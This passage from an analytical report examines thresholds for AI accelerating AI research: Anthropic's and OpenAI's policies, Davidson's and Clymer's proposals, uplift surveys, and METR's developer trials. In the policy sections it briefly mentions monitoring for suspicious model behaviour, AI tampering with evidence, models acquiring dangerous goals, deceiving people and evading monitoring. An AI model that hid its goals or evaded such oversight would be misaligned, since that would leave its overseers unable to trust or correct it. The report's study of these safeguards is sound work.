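The three-generation requirement applies to the baseline, so that one unusually large jump between two past models doesn't set the record that later progress has to double. Anthropic doesn't say how many generations the faster pace must last. It can act on a doubling it only expects, so it need not wait for a full year of data.

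The test requires only that AI be a plausible cause, although Anthropic's summary of it uses the stricter word "likely". A low standard is reasonable here, because a company that insisted on proof might wait years for it.

The two baselines exclude cases that a simple multiplier would include. Suppose that before AI contributed much, the fastest extended pace of progress was ninefold growth in effective compute a year. A chip shortage then cuts growth to threefold a year, and AI help restores it to ninefold. The progress multiplier is 2, because ninefold growth would take two years without AI (3 × 3 = 9). Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because progress is no faster than it used to be. Suppose instead that a huge purchase of chips would have raised growth to 27-fold a year without AI, and AI help raises it further to 81-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as the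 old record (9 × 9 = 81) but only a third faster than it would be without AI, so this case doesn't count either.

Anthropic revised the threshold in July because people had asked about the first of these cases. It reasons that if other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution, progress may continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. This is a fair description of a runaway process, but it leaves two gaps. First, even at a constant pace, people might be doing much less of the research and understanding less of it. Second, if the chip shortage ended, the pace could jump from 9-fold to 81-fold without any improvement in the AI, which would surprise Anthropic unless it had expected the shortage to end.

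### Why 9 becomes 81

Anthropic illustrates a doubling with a baseline year in which training compute grows 3 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean growth of about 81 times in a year, not 18. Growth in effective compute multiplies from year to year. After one baseline year a developer has 9 times as much as at the start, and after a second it has 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. A developer that doubles its pace gets both years' growth in one. In general, if effective compute normally grows by a factor g each year, a developer moving m times as fast gets

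growth in one year = g^m

With g = 9, 18-fold growth in a year gives an m of only about 1.32. A company that used 18 as its trigger would therefore act when progress was about a third faster, believing its speed had doubled. The error grows as the baseline rises. At the 35-fold growth Anthropic estimated in 2024, doubling to 70 is an acceleration of only about 20%.

If AI speeds up only the algorithms in this example, an overall progress multiplier of 2 requires an algorithmic progress multiplier of 3. Training compute still triples in the year, so algorithms must improve by a factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27, which would ordinarily take three years. If compute instead grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency sixfold a year, as in the estimates given earlier, the required algorithmic multiplier is about 2.8.

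The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of multiple. If progress without AI were ninefold a year, the thousandfold growth in the 2024 wording would take a little over three years at that pace, so a threshold that looked like a doubling would in practice have required AI to triple the speed of progress. A baseline from the past is hard to dispute, but it goes out of date. The counterfactual baseline in version 3.4 stays current, but it depends on an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

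### What Anthropic must do

In 2024 Anthropic required any model that crossed its threshold to meet at least the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic expected that a dramatic acceleration would also require protection against hostile states. If the company could not put the required safeguards in place, even with interim measures, it would withdraw the model from use and pause training any model at least as capable.

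Since version 3.0 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated AI research, its own plan includes:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- central logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models
- systematic tests of Claude's alignment, including study of its internal workings
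- an internal team that finds ways around Claude's safeguards better than outside participants in its reward programme do
- public risk reports on the status of all this, with review by at least one outside expert body.

Much of this is already under way, whatever the multiplier is. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, and it publishes risk reports every three to six months. It also describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not "hard commitments".

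The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer past the threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither a leading state nor its own chief executive could cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing its models, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. The developer should also account for the possibility that AI has tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards alone, arguing that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

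Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't by itself require Anthropic to stop. It promises to delay development in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, which is probably when a pause would hurt the company most. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

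The threshold directly creates one obligation. If a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and the public version omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give an external reviewer a nearly complete version and let the reviewer publish an assessment.

### OpenAI's fivefold test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement, which measure different things. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This level measures labour, in a way close to parallel labour acceleration, so a model could reach it while speeding up overall progress only a little.

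OpenAI's Critical level is fully automated AI research. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is an improvement of one model generation, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks). The company would have to be able to sustain this pace for several months. If a generation is a fixed amount of progress, this is a fivefold acceleration over 2024. At that acceleration, the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example would become growth of 9^5, or about 59,000 times, in a year.

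The High level requires stronger security for the model. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On paper this is a much stronger consequence than Anthropic's, but OpenAI had yet to define what would count as adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out this gap, and the later critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objected that OpenAI had never filled it. Fortune (2025) also reported that the new framework left room to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

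OpenAI has already had to act on the same instruction to halt development in another category, cybersecurity. In August 2026 it found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in that category. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and stopped many other jobs until they met new security requirements. Some work on Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI also took these steps because another of its models had breached Hugging Face, so they can't be attributed to the Critical threshold alone. Still, the case suggests that "halt further development" can mean a disruptive but partial slowdown while the company works out the missing safeguards.

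OpenAI announced at the same time that it would change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change as a rewrite of the company's main security document. OpenAI was still using the self-improvement category in November, when its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) included tests for the High level. GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

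OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's and the European Union's AI laws. It sorts models into tiers of loss-of-control risk by how independently they can work and how well they can deceive people and evade monitoring. The tier definitions don't include the pace of research. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The fivefold test is therefore part of OpenAI's own policy, not its account of what the law requires.

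### Proposals from outside the companies

Davidson proposed a threshold for software progress alone in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He places the danger point at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. He gives several reasons for choosing this figure. AI would probably have to automate more than three quarters of research tasks to triple the pace. If a company normally halves its training requirements every year, tripling the pace would cut them to an eighth, which Davidson compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training compute. Prompting, fine-tuning and software tools would also improve three times as fast, and the pace might soon rise well beyond that.

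Davidson wants companies to act at a doubling because he considers a tripling so dangerous. His warning sign is three years' worth of software progress within 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The long window makes a lucky streak less likely to trigger the warning. If AI is very probably the cause, luck is less of a concern, and one year's progress in six months would be enough. He thinks a company that sees the warning sign should pause unless it already has strong protections, including security against well-resourced states, safeguards against AI corrupting its successors, and an outside body that approves high-stakes decisions. If the company can't tell whether AI is responsible, he thinks it should pause at least long enough to investigate.

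Davidson's numbers look higher than Anthropic's because they apply to software progress alone rather than to overall progress. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each contribute a factor of 3, so tripling the pace of software progress doubles the pace of overall progress. Davidson's danger point is then the same as Anthropic's threshold, and his warning sign corresponds to an overall multiplier of 1.5.

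*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out two thresholds that 20 experts had broadly agreed on at a two-day workshop. A company reaches the first when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Managers can at least imagine this choice, which makes it easier to discuss than a year without AI. Clymer and colleagues recommend that by this point a company should understand every safety-critical detail of how it trains and tests its models, and be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse its computing power.

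AI agents cross the second threshold if they can improve within about a year to the point where they could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They must be able to do so with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training, and with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By then, developers should have security that can withstand the best-resourced attackers and should quickly tell their governments about any catastrophic risk that emerges. Clymer and colleagues call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and acknowledge that AI may never cross the second.

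They also quote Google DeepMind's 2025 concern that someone might misuse a model that accelerates AI progress, leading to "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". This description emphasizes who gets hold of the model. OpenAI's Critical level also covers the danger that, even without theft or misuse, progress becomes too fast for the developer to oversee.

| Threshold | What it measures | When it is crossed | What follows |
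|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Aggregate AI capabilities, or ability to replace research staff | Twice the pace, against two baselines, plausibly because of AI; or full replacement at up to 5 times the cost | Logging, security and alignment goals; external review of heavily redacted reports; delay only in some competitive situations |
| OpenAI, High | Research labour | Like a mid-career engineer for every researcher, against 2024 | Stronger security |
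| OpenAI, Critical | Time per model generation, or ability of a research agent | One fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months; or a superhuman research scientist | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Davidson, warning | Software progress | Three years' progress in 18 months, against 2020–23, plausibly because of AI | Pause unless protections are in place |
| Davidson, danger | Software progress | AI could triple the 2020–23 pace | The warning sign should already have led to a pause |
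| Clymer and colleagues, first | Research labour | Losing AI would hurt more than losing half the technical staff | Understand safety-critical work; detect misuse of compute |
| Clymer and colleagues, second | Speed of reaching catastrophic capabilities | Within about a year, with limited compute and little human help | Tell governments; secure models against the strongest attackers |

### Is 2 the right number?

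The reasons for setting the threshold at a multiplier of 2 are mostly practical. Progress is uneven and estimates of the baseline are poor, as Epoch AI's wide interval for efficiency gains shows, so a company could easily mistake a good year for a 20% acceleration. A doubling is easier to distinguish from chance, especially over several model generations. If AI's contribution grows gradually, a threshold of 2 also leaves some time before the pace triples. However, nothing special is known to happen at 2, and Burtsev's work suggests that progress could become self-sustaining below that multiplier or fail to do so above it.

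A threshold set at a doubling of the pace of progress may not leave enough time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare. If a company starts when its pace has just doubled, it will make at least four years' worth of progress at the old rate before it is ready. This is a strong argument for adding a lower threshold. OpenAI gives the same reason for its High level, which is meant to ensure that the company has invested heavily in safety and security before reaching Critical. Anthropic writes that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding consequences, "may be sensible", but version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't include any for the pace of AI research.

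A low trigger will produce more false alarms, and how much they matter depends on what a company does in response. If a suspected multiplier of 1.3 led it to keep better logs and start work on security, a false alarm would do little harm, and the work would probably be useful anyway. But a company that had to halt training at that point would be under great pressure to explain the evidence away.

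OpenAI's fivefold test has the opposite problem. If a generation of progress took four weeks, the change would be hard to dispute. But the company would have to observe this for several months, and six months at five times the 2024 pace would bring two and a half years of progress. A trigger this high would come too late to be the main warning. The other indicator, a superhuman research scientist, should come first, but OpenAI doesn't define it precisely enough for an outsider to check. The critique of OpenAI's red line makes this point and adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an external evaluator.

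Tests of specific tasks are easier to run than any measurement of pace. In 2024 Anthropic used one as a checkpoint. If a model could not do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, the company considered it safe to conclude that the model was below the AI research threshold. Davidson suggests a similar test with ten research tasks. If AI can't do five of them by itself, he thinks it is very unlikely to triple the pace of progress. He wants this test mainly as protection against a sudden acceleration, in which the pace might triple soon after it doubles.

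A model that fails such tests is probably too weak to transform research, but one that passes may still add little to the pace, because the tasks leave out most of what slows researchers down. Companies can switch to a harder test each time a model passes, but eventually they run out of tests that a model capable enough to matter could still fail. A sensible policy would therefore use task tests to decide when to start looking closely, begin expensive preparations when the multiplier is somewhat below 2, and finish them by the time it reaches 2.

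The developer would still control the wording. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes, so outsiders can see when the threshold changes. But in the July revision, Anthropic settled that a constant pace would not count, however much AI contributed. The company was already reporting large productivity gains from its models at the time. It gave a substantive reason for the change and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

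## Asking researchers how much AI speeds them up

A company that wants to know how close it is to its threshold can start by asking its staff how much AI speeds them up. A survey is cheap, and the company can repeat it for every new model, including models that outsiders cannot use. But surveys tend to give higher figures than experiments. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March 2026, while outside estimates for the company that spring were about 1.55-fold and 2.5-fold.

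### Building the question

The designer of an uplift survey has to decide whom to ask, what "without AI" means, which answers to offer and how to average the responses. Anthropic's March poll, run on Slack while staff were trying out an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, shows how much these choices matter. The *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), the document on tests and risks that Anthropic published with that model, gives the poll's wording.

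The poll asked people how much AI had sped up their output over the past week, compared with having no access to any model. They were to consider only core team projects that they would have worked on with or without AI, and a quick estimate was enough. The possible answers were 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10, and 20 or more. In all, 130 people replied.

Replying was voluntary, and the poll told people to skip the question if they had not made meaningful use of Mythos Preview. Excluding these people makes sense for measuring the model's effect on its users, but it overstates the gain for the company. If 100 of 150 employees use a model and triple their output while the other 50 gain nothing, a poll of users gives an average speedup of 3x, but the average over all staff is about 2.3x.

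Working with no AI at all is a clear baseline for comparison, but it is hard to imagine. One employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had not personally written any code for about five months. Someone in that position has to guess how fast they would now be at coding without AI.

The answer scale also introduces errors. Someone whose output has quadrupled must choose 3 or 5, and someone slowed down by AI cannot report it because the lowest answer is 1. METR's early-2025 trial found that developers could be slower with AI while believing they were faster. The number the analyst assigns to "20 or more" can also change the average substantially.

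Suppose five people answer 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 20. There are three common ways to average their answers:

- The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by five: 27.75 ÷ 5 = 5.55.
- The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product: 225^(1/5), or about 2.95.
- The median is the middle answer, 2.

A company could truthfully call any of these its average gain. If the last person had answered 5 instead of 20, the arithmetic mean would fall to 2.55 and the geometric mean to about 2.24, but the median would stay at 2.

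If all five answers were exactly right, and the five people had produced equal amounts before AI, the arithmetic mean would give the growth in their combined output. But people probably misjudge their gain by some factor rather than by a fixed amount. If two people each have a true gain of 2, one might say 1 and the other 4. The geometric mean of those answers is the correct 2, while the arithmetic mean is 2.5. METR gives this as a possible reason for using the geometric mean, but says the deeper problem is that nobody knows how to infer the pace of AI progress from individual answers.

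### What the surveys found

In late 2024, four researchers at the frontier of AI estimated how much faster AI research and development was going than it would have without any AI from after 2022. Their median estimate was 1.15 times as fast. They estimated the progress multiplier, whereas later surveys asked people about their own work, so the low figure does not show that individual gains were equally small.

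A year later Anthropic published a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers. According to *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025), they reported a productivity gain of 50%, up from 20% the year before. They used Claude for about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and said they would not have done 27% of the work without it.

The next survey appeared in February, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Sixteen people estimated increases of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. These correspond to multiples of 1.3 to 8, with a mean of 2.52. With so few people, one answer can noticeably change the mean. If only one person reported 700%, the mean multiple for the other 15 was about 2.15.

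For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a wide spread of answers and a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". That is about 59% higher than the earlier 2.52, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the surveys used different kinds of average and had very different numbers of respondents. Using the arithmetic mean for Mythos Preview would widen the gap, because the arithmetic mean is never lower than the geometric mean. The poll was also meant to compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 directly, which is a better way to measure the difference because the same people answer about both models in the same way.

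Anthropic still cited this poll in June 2026, but by then it described the figure of about 4 as the median. Respondents could not choose 4, so the median of the 130 answers could be exactly 4 only if the two middle answers were 3 and 5. The figure is therefore best read as "somewhere between 3 and 5".

METR ran a larger and more careful survey between February and April 2026. It covered 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), academic directories, the social network X and its staff's own contacts. One question was about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three others were about value:

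- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills but no AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

The median answers to the value questions corresponded to gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and the median answer for speed was 3 times. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

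Comparing answers to the three value questions also shows whether people answer consistently. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match one month's work with it should also say they would have produced about half the value in one month without it, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers. METR had also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because several people lose time coordinating, but it found no clear difference. Many respondents probably had a general sense that AI helped them a lot but did not work out each quantity separately.

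The estimate of 1.3 for March 2025 is close to the gain of about 32% that developers in METR's trial believed they were getting at the time. This agreement is poor evidence for the estimate, because the trial found that the developers' beliefs were wrong.

### Why people report more speed than value

METR gives an example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website. Suppose the academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on the site, which would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours. The same week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so the academic can truthfully report a speed-up of 3.9. But if the website is worth no more than 4 hours of ordinary work, the week is no more valuable than it would have been without AI.

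Such tasks explain some of the gap between speed and value, but a gap can appear without them. In one of METR's worked examples, AI makes half of an engineer's work five times as fast. The speed-up on the engineer's current tasks is then 3, but the gain in value is only 2.24 by the square-root formula used earlier. The survey's medians, 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value, are somewhat further apart than this. METR had expected an even larger gap.

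Speed can also understate the value of AI. A researcher might use AI to try an approach that would otherwise have been too difficult, and get a much better result in the same number of hours. METR still thinks that researchers' answers to questions about speed are too high overall.

Asking about value does not remove the other biases. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusual views about AI. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each, which probably drew in some people with no strong opinion but cannot have eliminated this bias. Staff at an AI company may also want their employer's product to look useful. Many people also enjoy working with AI, which can make a week feel more productive than it was.

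METR examined the seven respondents who had reported gains of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because their accounts did not fit its sense of what AI agents could do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. The remaining two had given too little information to judge. The sample is small, but these findings are a good reason not to let the highest answers determine an average.

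METR's employees reported lower gains in value than any other group in the survey. They knew about METR's earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them, and may have corrected for this or overcorrected. Or their work may include fewer tasks on which AI helps a great deal and give them less freedom to switch to such tasks. METR leans weakly towards the view that they corrected their answers without overcorrecting. If that is right, the other groups' answers are too high, and telling people about past errors before they answer could make a survey more accurate.

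### The dispute over the fourfold gain

Anthropic first published the figure of 4 without saying what people had been asked or what the number meant, and Greenblatt objected to this in his post for Redwood Research. The simplest reading was that AI had accelerated serial labour by a factor of 4, which he thought very unlikely. If he came to believe it, he would expect AI to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4 years.

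Greenblatt had low confidence in his own guess of 1.55, but he thought that well-informed employees who had thought about the question in detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. He was especially unhappy because outsiders could not use Mythos Preview, so the poll was almost the only direct public evidence of how much it sped up research. Anthropic had written that it took the result "seriously" and that the result matched the company's experience, but Greenblatt could not tell whether Anthropic believed in a fourfold gain.

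The Opus 4.7 system card addressed some of this by publishing the poll question. Anthropic wrote that it was very unsure of the figure and did not expect quick reactions to such a question to be reliable, particularly because many staff were doing different kinds of work than when models were weaker. It considered the poll somewhat useful for tracking changes over time. In June, it expected the true figure to be somewhat lower but still called the overall claim plausible.

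Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to check the figure without relying on researchers' opinions of their own productivity (Kwa 2026). He started from Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in merged code. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI has not helped with the rest of their work, and that research output follows the same square-root formula, with code and other work as the two inputs. Under these assumptions, the eightfold rise in code multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

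This formula assumes a particular answer to the question of how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the formula above. A lower value means that code is of little use without more of the other work, and a higher value means that it can largely replace it. Kwa repeated the calculation for other values, and the result hardly changed:

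| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, because they need more of everything else. To produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, which would free a lot of time for other work. At an elasticity of 2, they spend most of their time coding, so a coding speed-up of 4.8 is enough for the same output. At about eight times the original code output, these effects happen to cancel almost exactly, leaving the overall research speed-up about the same at either elasticity. Kwa therefore thinks the amount of code people produce is a better starting point than how much faster they write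 it.

The calculation is much more sensitive to what the extra code is worth. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's AI-written code were longer than necessary by that central estimate, useful code would have risen only by a factor of 4.4. Kwa also expects AI to speed up unimportant code more than important code. Adjusting for that alone lowers the gain in research output to a factor of between 2.33 and 2.66, and adjusting for the extra length as well lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

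Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was probably writing most of it, and has since risen to 8 times that old level without the code becoming noticeably wordier. His central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone. Other people at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His method also assumes that researchers spend their time where it does the most good, and he admits that they may write some code because it is convenient or fun.

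AI's help with non-coding work, which Kwa leaves out, could explain some of the gap between 2.5 and 4. If AI also made the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times as productive, his simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. He still thinks the poll's figure should be lowered because it is self-reported. Greenblatt's 1.55 is harder to reconcile with an eightfold rise in code, unless much of that code is unnecessary or does little for research. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by randomly sampling merged code and asking the teams concerned what they would have given up to have it.

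### A better question and procedure

A company that wanted a more reliable figure could ask:

> Think about the work you finished in the past four weeks. Suppose you had worked without AI tools of any kind, but with the same colleagues and computing power, and had been free to choose different tasks. How many weeks would you have needed to produce work equally valuable to your team?

Dividing the answer by four gives the gain in value, so an answer of eight weeks means a gain of 2. People can give any number, including one below four if AI slowed them down. The words "free to choose your tasks differently" keep Cadillac tasks from inflating the answer, because people count only the time they would have needed to produce something just as useful.

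The company could then run the survey as follows:

1. Pick people at random from the technical staff, including those who rarely use AI, and follow up with anyone who doesn't reply.
2. Tell them about past gaps between belief and measurement. Then ask them to list the main things they finished and mark any they would not have attempted without AI. This takes longer than a Slack poll, but METR's participants complained of fatigue, so the rest of the survey should be short.
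3. Ask the main question, and then ask what fraction of the value they would have produced in four weeks without AI. If someone answers "eight weeks" and "nine tenths", an interviewer should go back over both answers with them.
4. Ask managers about their teams. METR recommends managers or productivity researchers because they are closer to decisions about what AI is worth paying for. They may also notice costs that individuals miss, such as the hours colleagues spend reviewing one person's extra code.
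5. Compare the highest answers with the work itself.
6. Publish the wording, the response rate, the time people spent on it and the full spread of answers, with both the median and the geometric mean.
7. Repeat the survey with the same people and the same wording. If people overestimate by a constant factor, the trend will still be right. But Kwa suspects that misplaced effort grows as AI gets more useful, in which case even the trend would be too steep.

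Greenblatt cares less about a representative sample than about hearing from employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means and are interested in AI forecasting. He would also like an outside organisation to interview staff and leaders at several companies in the same way, and each company to state precisely its own view and those of key individuals. Informed respondents would probably avoid some basic mistakes, but they may share the same theories about AI progress. A company could survey both a representative sample and a group of informed employees and report the results separately, since a large difference would be informative.

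METR also asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent said 29% of a month's salary for a month's access, which is consistent with a large gain in productivity. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and because most of the benefit of an employee's AI tools goes to the employer. It suggests asking employers instead, and taking the tools away from some participants for a month so that people answer knowing they might lose them.

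## Testing the speed-up in controlled trials

In a controlled trial, researchers time people doing some of their work without AI, whereas people answering a survey have to imagine working without it. METR ran a trial with experienced programmers in early 2025 and found that AI tools made them slower, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR started a second trial with newer tools that August, but by then so many programmers were avoiding work without AI that METR did not trust the result.

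### Why METR randomised tasks

One programmer may take an hour over a job that takes another three. If a trial with only 16 developers barred a random half of them from using AI, chance differences between the two groups could easily hide an effect of 20% or create a false one.

METR randomised tasks rather than developers. Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. Slow developers are then slow in both conditions, so differences between people largely cancel out. This design also gave METR 246 random assignments, one per task, whereas randomising developers would have given it 16.

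Before the toss, the developers forecast how long each task would take them with and without AI. METR used the no-AI forecasts to allow for difficulty. The toss could not influence these forecasts, so they make the estimate more precise without biasing it. The estimate comes from the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

Here T is the time a task took, F is the forecast, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of 0.174 means tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer. By chance, they were also slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the rest, and adjusting for the forecasts reduced the difference to 19%.

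Listing the tasks in advance also keeps out most Cadillac tasks, so the trial measures something close to uplift on old tasks. A developer with AI can finish more tasks by splitting them up, or write more lines of code by accepting wordy AI code, without getting more done, but neither has much effect on how long a listed task takes.

### The 2025 result

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 developers who maintain large open-source projects. On average, the projects had more than a million lines of code and the developers had worked on them for five years. They fixed bugs, added features and reorganised code in tasks of about two hours each, and another developer usually reviewed the result. METR paid the 16 developers $150 an hour.

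When allowed to use AI, the developers chose their own tools or used none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. METR provided subscriptions and basic training. The developers reported their own times and usually recorded their screens.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. METR also offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts money for accurate forecasts, and they predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). After the trial, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

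These are changes in time, which convert to speed by division. A task that takes 19% longer is done at 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84, times the speed, while a 20% cut in time would mean 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, times the speed. The developers thus overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody has shown that this factor holds for other people or better tools, so dividing later survey answers by it may not be valid.

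The developers were wrong about AI's average effect, but they could partly predict how it varied across tasks. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they had forecast the largest time savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take also correlated with the actual times, with coefficients of about 0.6.

### Looking for the cause of the slowdown

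METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible on screen.

Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it did not help.
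- They knew their projects very well. The slowdown was larger on kinds of task they had done often.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that the AI made stray edits in unrelated places.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line keeps old data working.

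METR found evidence against six other possible explanations for the slowdown, most of which concern flaws in the experiment. Developers might have cheated, but METR saw AI use in only 3 of 54 labelled recordings of tasks where AI was prohibited. Developers might also have misreported their times, but timing the recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% using the developers' own reports on the same tasks. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI, and those who finished every task they had promised to do were 21% slower.

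For the remaining ten, the evidence was mixed or missing. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they used AI, which might mean they were doing more than the task required. But that difference could easily be chance, and the developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others. Some developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. After the trial, 69% of participants kept using Cursor, and one said working with AI took less effort. Feeling less tired might also explain part of the mistaken belief, if people judge how fast they worked by how tired they feel.

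All of these comparisons split an already small sample, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single one.

### How far the result applies

The trial had 16 developers, so it is weak evidence that AI slowed such people down by any particular amount. The interval starts at a 2% slowdown, so the true effect might have been close to zero. The trial is much stronger evidence against a large speed-up on these tasks, because a 20% cut in time lies far outside the interval.

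Critics have also pointed to the developers' lack of practice with the tools. Almost all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found no improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more experience than that seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that long practice might help. A second developer later reported that they had misstated their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this person down, and including them brought the estimated speed-up for experienced users to about zero.

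Hourly pay rewards slow work whether or not developers use AI, so it should not affect the comparison much. METR decided against a bonus for each finished task because developers might have split up their tasks or lowered their standards.

The type of work studied is the main limit on how widely the result applies. A maintainer who already knows a project well has little to gain from an assistant that doesn't, and Becker and colleagues say their findings are compatible with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code. Staff at AI companies maintain large training systems, but they also write short, throwaway programs to test ideas, and AI probably helps more with those.

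### The follow-up and why METR distrusted it

For the second trial, METR recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, many from smaller and newer projects. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomised each one. It now paid the developers $50 an hour.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x |
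| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22x |
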